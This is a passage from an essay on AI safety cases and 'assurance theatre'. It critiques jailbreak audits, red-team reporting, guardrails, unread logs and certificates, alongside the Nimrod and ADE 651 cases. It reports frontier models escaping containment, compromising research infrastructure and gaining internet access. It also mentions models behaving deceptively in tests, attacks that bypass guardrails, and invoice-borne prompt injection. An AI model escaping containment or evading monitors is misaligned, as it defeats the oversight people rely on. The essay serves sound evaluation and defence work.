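They argue that a single check cannot do all three jobs, because the necessary information arrives at different times. This is convincing for a robot, since nobody can check a movement before it begins. Their calculation is less convincing, because they only assume that the layers succeed with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 before working out the probability that all three do.

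| Calculation | Probability that the run is safe |
|---|---|
| 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2, whatever the dependence between layers | 0.770 |
| 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92, if the layers are independent | 0.787 |
| First result plus 0.02 for each pair of layers that may fail together, presented as a lower bound | 0.830 |
| Previous result minus 0.004 for all three failing together, presented as exact | 0.826 |
| 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, if each layer makes the next one's work easier, presented as exact | 0.857 |

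The supposed lower bound of 0.830 is higher than the exact value of 0.826 because the formula adds the overlaps between pairs without subtracting the triple overlap, which gives an upper bound. The two exact values also disagree because their inputs are incompatible. If the operational layer succeeds in 90% of all runs and in 94% of those that pass the user layer, the two layers must fail together in 4.3% of runs, not 2%.

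The probabilities are also only loosely connected to evidence. The 0.95 is based on results for other safeguards in web, coding and robot tests. The 0.90 is an assumption about a purpose-built checker, and a study of how often language models miss out-of-domain questions is cited as background. Bensalem and colleagues call the estimates illustrative and describe their bounds as a target for certification rather than ready-to-use certificates.

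In Littlewood and Rushby's system, either channel can prevent the accident, so adding a second channel reduces the risk. But the robot's three layers each guard against a different danger, so all three have to work. Three layers that each work at least 90% of the time can therefore leave 23% of runs unsafe. To guarantee a total failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000, however the layers' failures depend on one another, their individual failure rates would have to add up to no more than that figure.

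Shared failures are dangerous in a design where either channel is enough. In a design where all the layers have to work, they leave more runs safe than independent failures would at the same individual failure rates, because several failures fall in the same run.

### What AI developers and regulators ask for

OpenAI adopted the language of safety cases after its own containment had failed. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal cybersecurity test in which models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out stronger monitoring and security. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after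 a research model gained limited internet access.

During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

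OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company had its strongest models attack its containment and that they found weaknesses, including new routes to the internet. This was a severe test in Mayo's sense because it could find flaws and did. The findings rule out any claim that the earlier containment was perfect by Littlewood and Rushby's standard, and the repaired version needs its own evidence.

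According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Someone still has to decide to give that order, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August that the company halts a process if staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The payment agent makes about four payments in 35 seconds and 208 in half an hour. A fast halt only limits the damage, so a claim that no damage occurs has to rest on the containment.

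The standard of proof is less clear. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of highly capable models. An internal group recommends which safeguards are enough, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework doesn't give a tolerable failure rate, so an outsider can't work out how many clean tests would be enough.

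Other developers publish similar arguments. In October 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report that judged the risk of sabotage by its models to be very low but not completely negligible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as revised in September 2025, calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached certain dangerous capability levels.

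In all these arrangements, the developer writes the argument and controls much of the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes outside auditors with access to confidential information. Its four levels of assurance range from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that should withstand attempts at deception. OpenAI has also called for public bodies to evaluate models before release and to support independent assessments. Access matters as much as independence, because an auditor who sees only the tests a developer selects cannot tell how many others failed.

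The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes close to requiring a safety case for the most capable models. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter must send regulators a report that explains why the risks are acceptable, states the safety margins and describes foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. They must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and try to prevent models from behaving deceptively in tests. OpenAI (2026) presents its governance framework as an account of how its practices align with the code.

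The code sets no general limit on the probability of harm. Developers define their own risk levels, mainly by what a model can do. They must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five clean samples are compatible with a violation rate as high as 45%, so they can help officials understand an evaluation but not check its conclusion.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

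On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and touched a hot-air duct. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had supported the work without properly checking it.

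The safety case rated fuel leaks as improbable, meaning that a leak might affect one or two aircraft in the life of the fleet. Existing maintenance data showed about 40 leaks a year, enough to disprove that rating, but the people who prepared the case did not use the data.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage such mistakes, because a team that has to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. On this view, engineers should try to show how the system could cause harm.

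Defenders reply that the Nimrod case was a bad example of a sound method. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have people who know the system write them, and call them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong. Littlewood and Rushby add that certification by fixed standards relies on a similar argument, but leaves it implicit. Abolishing safety cases would leave the assumptions in place and make them harder to challenge.

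Bloomfield and Rushby address bias by subjecting each case to organised challenge and accepting it only if no credible new information would overturn it. This is a better safeguard than a second signature, which the Nimrod case had. Its value depends on whether the challengers have the time, access and incentive to find a fault. The payment company could give the table for Rule A, the bank statements and the change records to someone outside the project, and pay that person for each defeating fact they find.

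## Assurances that look like evidence and are not

The independent adviser on the Nimrod safety case supported it without properly checking the work, and might have supported a much worse one just as readily. This is assurance theatre, a procedure that is presented as evidence of safety but would have produced much the same result if the system had been unsafe. A procedure can be assurance theatre even if nobody meant to deceive, because sincere trust in a check doesn't make it any better at revealing problems.

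### Security theatre and rituals of verification

The term adapts "security theater", which the security specialist Bruce Schneier coined in 2003. *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) defines it as measures that make people feel more secure without making them so. One example is asking every visitor to an office building for photo identification. Attackers have identity cards too, so a valid card is almost no evidence of a visitor's intentions.

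Schneier's definition is about protection, while assurance theatre is about evidence. Clearer instructions may make the payment company's agent safer but give the company no evidence that the agent is safer, whereas a severe test provides evidence without making the agent any safer.

In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, the accounting scholar Michael Power describes how auditing in Britain and North America spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment after the early 1980s. He attributes this growth to political demands for accountability, and argues that people came to expect more from audits than audits could deliver. Auditors often examined an organisation's procedures for checking itself, which are easier to inspect than the quality of its teaching or medical care.

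In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) describe the same problem in safety engineering. They use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance when none is warranted, and they find it in both daily practice and past accidents.

### The ADE 651 bomb detector

The ADE 651 was a plastic handle with a swivelling antenna. Its British seller, James McCormick, claimed the antenna would point towards explosives up to a kilometre away. In *If Karachi airport used fake bomb detectors, they should have known better*, Sutherland (2014) describes a hollow box with no circuits and no visible power source.

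McCormick had earlier distributed a similar device, the MOLE, which US researchers tested. It scored perfectly when the operator could see where the explosive was, according to a magazine feature excerpted in Longreads' *How a British businessman named James McCormick made millions selling fake bomb-detectors*. The researchers then hid the explosive so that nobody taking part in a trial knew where it was. The National Institute of Justice's *Double-Blind Field Evaluation of the MOLE Programmable Detection System* reports six correct answers in 20 trials, when guessing would have produced about five.

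The first result was no evidence that the device worked. A slight tilt of the wrist swings the antenna, so an operator who knows the answer can get a perfect score with a useless device, even unintentionally. The blind trials were a severe test because a device that found the explosive 90% of the time would get six or fewer correct answers less than once in a billion such tests. Guessing would get at least six correct 38% of the time.

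Sutherland belonged to a University of Cambridge team that ran blind trials of the ADE 651 itself and found that it did no better than chance. Schneier notes in *The Doghouse* that the device's proponents often blamed such failures on the operator, who supposedly had to be rested and have a steady pulse. Because they could explain any miss this way, no miss could count as evidence against the device.

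In *R -v- James McCormick*, the judge, Hone (2013), sentenced McCormick to ten years in prison and said that McCormick had sold over 7,000 ADE devices for up to $30,000 each. They cost less than $50 to make. The jury found that McCormick knew they didn't work, which made the sales a fraud, but soldiers in Iraq believed in them. At a checkpoint, an antenna that stayed still was not evidence of anything, whatever McCormick knew or the soldier believed.

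### Four questions to ask of any assurance

The definition leads to four questions:

- Could the check have failed?
- Would anyone have noticed a violation?
- Were the cases like those the agent meets in use?
- Would a failure have changed the decision?

The excuse that operators were tired could explain any missed detection by the ADE 651, a fake bomb detector, so no failure counted as evidence against the device. Someone who approves every prompt without reading it won't notice a violation, so their approval isn't evidence that the system stayed within bounds. Volkswagen's cars passed their emissions tests because their software detected laboratory conditions and reduced emissions during the test.

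How a vendor decides what to publish and release matters most to outsiders, who often see only the final outcome. If a vendor runs up to 20 tests of 59 payments each and publishes the first with no violations, an agent that violates its bounds on 5% of payments has a 63% chance of getting a clean report. If the vendor would have released the agent whatever the tests found, the release is not evidence of safety.

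### Perfect scores on known attacks

In March 2025, the London firm Holistic AI published an audit of Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model resisted all 37 of the audit's jailbreak prompts, which are messages written to make a model ignore its restrictions. Fortune reported the perfect score in *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* (Lazzaro, 2025), and Holistic AI told businesses they could deploy the model "with confidence".

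The model could have failed this check, since DeepSeek R1 blocked only 12 of the 37 prompts and Grok-3 blocked only one. But the prompts tested known exploits, such as Do Anything Now. Developers can train a model to refuse known exploits without making it resist new ones, which attackers are free to invent. Lakera, another security firm, tested the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its own attacks and gave it a risk score of 31.54 out of 100, where 0 would mean that it had resisted every attack (*Claude 3.7 Sonnet Risk Report*).

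The sample is also small. Even if the 37 prompts were a random sample of the attacks the model would face, a perfect score would rule out only success rates above 7.8%. At that rate, an attacker would need about 13 attempts on average to succeed.

Public test sets also become outdated. HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, uses 995 prompts from recorded conversations in which people attacked earlier Anthropic models. The original attackers could change tactics after each reply, but the leaderboard gives every model the same fixed prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team* lists results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated, which usually means that scores are too close to the maximum to show which models are better. A developer may also have trained its model on prompts that have been public for years.

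A perfect score is evidence that this version resisted these prompts when tested. That is useful after an update, because a new version that fails an old attack has clearly got worse. The easiest way to learn about new attacks is to have someone outside the development team write fresh versions of the old ones once the model is final, and keep them private until the test is over. For the payment agent, that person could turn each exploit into an invoice containing a request for a transfer to an unlisted account.

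### Red teams that find nothing

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Holistic AI gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet another 200 red-teaming prompts and again found no unsafe response. Its audit of GPT-4.5 later that month used 100 harmful and 100 benign red-teaming prompts, according to Axios' *Threat spotlight* (2025). If the Claude audit used the same mix, only 137 of its 237 prompts were meant to provoke a violation.

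Holistic AI's published account names some of the exploits and explains how people and a language model judged the replies. It does not report how many hours testers spent, whether they changed tactics after a refusal, or which kinds of attack they left out. Readers therefore can't tell how easily the exercise could have failed.

Hours matter in much the same way as the number of trials in the rule of three. Suppose a weakness would take a particular team τ hours to find on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. The probability that the team finds nothing in T hours is then

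e^(−T/τ).

If a team would take 100 hours on average to find a weakness, it will miss that weakness 90% of the time when it works for 10 hours, and 5% of the time when it works for 300. So if a team works for T hours and finds nothing, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, any weakness that it would find in less than T/3 hours on average. If nobody reports T, the exercise supports no such limit. The report should also describe the testers' skill and access, because a better team would find the same weakness sooner.

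A test that finds no failures should raise doubts about how hard the testers looked. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) reports that attacks spread over several messages succeeded at least 7.89% of the time against every frontier model in its tests. Cisco sells AI security products, but other researchers have found similar weaknesses.

Anthropic's report on safeguards against dangerous uses states that red-teaming and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, had revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that remedies were available for all of them. This result is less flattering than a perfect score but more informative, because it shows that the testers were able to find flaws.

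When a red team finds nothing, the result supports the claim that these people, using these methods, did not break the system in the time they had. Publishing the hours, the methods and the log of attempts takes very little effort, since the team should already have them. The company could also give the team a second copy of the agent with a deliberate weakness, such as a phrase that makes it skip the account lookup. If the team misses the planted weakness, its failure to break the real agent is weak evidence that the agent stays within bounds.

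### Certificates about management

In January 2025, Anthropic announced its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. To earn it, an organisation has to show an outside auditor that it sets policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and keeps improving its processes. Many software vendors also offer a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines controls over matters such as security and privacy.

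An organisation can fail these audits, and a buyer has good reason to prefer a vendor that passes, but the certificate is not evidence of what an agent does. An auditor who confirms that the vendor has a procedure for reviewing risks has not checked whether the agent sends payments to unlisted accounts. The vendor could also replace its model several times and keep the same certificate, even if one of the new models broke the rules far more often.

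Buyers often find very little evidence about how a system behaves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Only four of the agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Buyers can easily accept a certificate in place of this evidence because it is official and refers to AI.

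The certificate supports the claim that, at the time of the audit, the vendor had certain management processes and followed them to the auditor's satisfaction. If those processes include testing the agent, the vendor already has results it could publish with the certificate. A buyer could also pay the auditor to draw 59 of the agent's payments at random and compare them with the approved list. If all 59 complied, the check would support a limit of only 5% on the rate of violations, but the certificate alone supports no limit on that rate.

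### A guardrail's own approval

A guardrail is a monitor that checks an agent's inputs or actions while it runs, often using a language model. Suppose the payment company uses one to enforce Rule B, the ban on misleading suppliers, and advertises that the guardrail has approved every message suppliers receive. The guardrail blocks the messages it recognises as misleading and approves the rest, so the claim is true whether it catches 99% of misleading messages or none, and the likelihood ratio between those two cases is exactly 1.

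Cryptography can make such a statement more impressive. *Runtime Guardrails Are Only as Good as They Are Effective* (Brown, 2026) describes Proof-of-Guardrail, a system that researchers proposed in March 2026. It runs a guardrail in a protected part of a processor, which then signs a statement that that specific guardrail ran. A customer can check the signature without trusting the operator. The researchers acknowledge that the guardrail can make mistakes and that attackers can get around it.

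Brown also describes Attestable Audits, which uses similar hardware to prove that someone ran a particular safety test and got a particular score. That rules out a forged score, but the test may still be unlike real use. Brown thinks a system's architecture can show that it has a guardrail, but evidence that the guardrail works must come from someone with no stake in the answer. This conclusion benefits Brown, who runs a firm that sells independent assurance, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

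The signed statement does establish that a known program checked the message. This is valuable for Rule A, the ban on paying unlisted accounts, because people can verify the comparison of account numbers separately, and the signatures help to show that every order went through it. For Rule B, the company still has to find out how many misleading messages the guardrail catches. The cheapest way is to have an outsider plant known violations among honest messages without telling the operator which they are.

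### Logs that nobody reads

The company may keep a complete record of its agent's actions and point to the record as a safeguard. But if nobody reads it, the company won't learn from it whether there were a thousand violations or none. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a talk published by the Australian workplace regulator Comcare, the speaker considers a similar objection to written safety procedures on building sites, that they can't change how anyone works if workers don't read them. In *Catching One in Five*, a language model's notes of suspected bugs likewise had no effect on whether a test conversation passed.

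An unread log is evidence only that the company could investigate a problem after learning of it from somewhere else. Checking the log takes little work and would provide evidence about whether the system follows its rules. For Rule A, a short program can compare each day's payments with the approved list and alert a named person to any mismatch. For Rule B, someone could read ten randomly chosen messages a day, which takes about 61 hours a year at a minute each. If the reader finds no violations in those 3,650 messages and has not missed any, the violation rate is probably below 1 in 1,200.

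That limit would still allow about eight misleading messages a day, so it isn't strong evidence. It is still much better than the unread log, which supports no limit. A manager can check that someone is reading the sample by occasionally placing an invented violation in it and seeing whether anyone reports it.

### No reported incidents

In 2010, the Iraqi general in charge of countering explosives defended the ADE 651 detector partly by pointing to a fall in bombings. Bombings can fall for many reasons unrelated to a detector. A vendor that cites zero incidents has the same problem, and incidents may also have gone unreported.

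Suppose one in ten misled suppliers notices, and one in ten of those complains. The company then learns of 1% of violations. If the agent sends 300,000 messages in a month and nobody complains, the upper bound on the violation rate is 3/(300,000 × 0.01), or 1 in 1,000, so the agent could be misleading ten suppliers a day. If every violation were reported, the upper bound would be 1 in 100,000. Counting error messages instead of complaints may not help, since most of the failures observed in *Reason Less, Verify More* produced no error message.

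Reports are much better at revealing harm than at ruling it out. Fifteen reported cases were enough to raise the alarm about the RotaShield vaccine, but the vaccine would not have been shown to be harmless if fifteen months had passed without a report. A count of zero supports only the claim that no complaint reached the people counting. The vendor can easily strengthen this evidence by stating how many actions the agent took and how the vendor would have learned of a violation. The daily sample of ten messages would add reports that don't depend on suppliers noticing a problem.

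### What rituals are good for

Schneier has also defended security theatre. In the 2003 book *Beyond Fear*, which TechTarget's *What is security theater?* quotes, Schneier wrote that it "scares off stupid attackers". A thief who hears that the company logs every payment may choose another victim, even if nobody reads the logs. Such deterrence works only on people who know about the check and fear getting caught, so a log won't make an agent misread fewer account numbers.

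Schneier's *In Praise of Security Theater* argues that a reassuring ritual can do good when people are more afraid than the facts justify, because it brings their feelings closer to the real risk. This argument requires someone to know the real risk. Airlines, one of the essay's examples, have decades of accident statistics, but nobody knows whether customers of a new AI agent are too worried or not worried enough. Schneier adds that politicians and companies usually use security theatre to avoid the hard work of making people secure.

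Rituals also assign responsibility and create records. A manager who has to sign a certificate may ask questions before signing, and investigators know whom to ask afterwards. The Nimrod's maintenance data existed because people kept filling in the forms, even though the safety case didn't use them. Power never wanted to abolish audits either. In The Independent in the 1990s, Power warned that without strict outside oversight, public bodies and businesses tend towards fraud and waste, and called for a better balance between formal audits and more local, face-to-face accountability.

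A company can therefore have good reasons to keep its certificates and logs, but they do harm when they replace something better. Judge Hone accepted that Iraqi checkpoints also used other detection devices, and that nobody could link the ADE devices to a particular death. He still concluded that the ADE devices had promoted a false sense of security and in all probability contributed to deaths and injuries.

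### From "below 5%" to "never"

A sound audit can become a misleading assurance when people restate its result. Suppose an auditor checks 59 random payments from January to March, finds no violations, and reports that the violation rate was probably below 5%. The vendor writes in its summary that an audit found no violations. A salesperson then tells customers that the agent never pays an unlisted account.

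The table shows how well the same 59 payments test each claim. The last column gives the chance that an agent would pass even if the claim about it were false.

| Claim drawn from the 59 payments | Violation rate that would make it false | Violations per day at that rate | Chance of passing anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is below 5% | 5% | 500 | 4.8% |
| The rate is below 1% | 1% | 100 | 55% |
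| The rate is below 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 94% |
| The rate is below 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 99.4% |
| The agent never commits a violation | 1 in a million, for example | 1 every 100 days | 99.99% |

The auditor's test is a severe test of the first claim but only appears to test the last. Whether a test is good evidence depends on the claim it is supposed to support.

People can also broaden a claim without changing its number. "Below 5% from January to March" becomes "below 5%", and a customer applies it to a model the vendor installed in April. "No payments to unlisted accounts" becomes "no fraud", although nobody checked whether a thief's account was on the list. "The monitor blocked every forbidden order" becomes "the agent is safe", which also covers messages the monitor never read.

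Each shorter version is easier to remember and sell, and the person who repeats it may never have seen the original. The auditor can make the result harder to shorten by stating the rule, period, sample size and model version in the same sentence, so that anyone quoting it can only leave them out deliberately.
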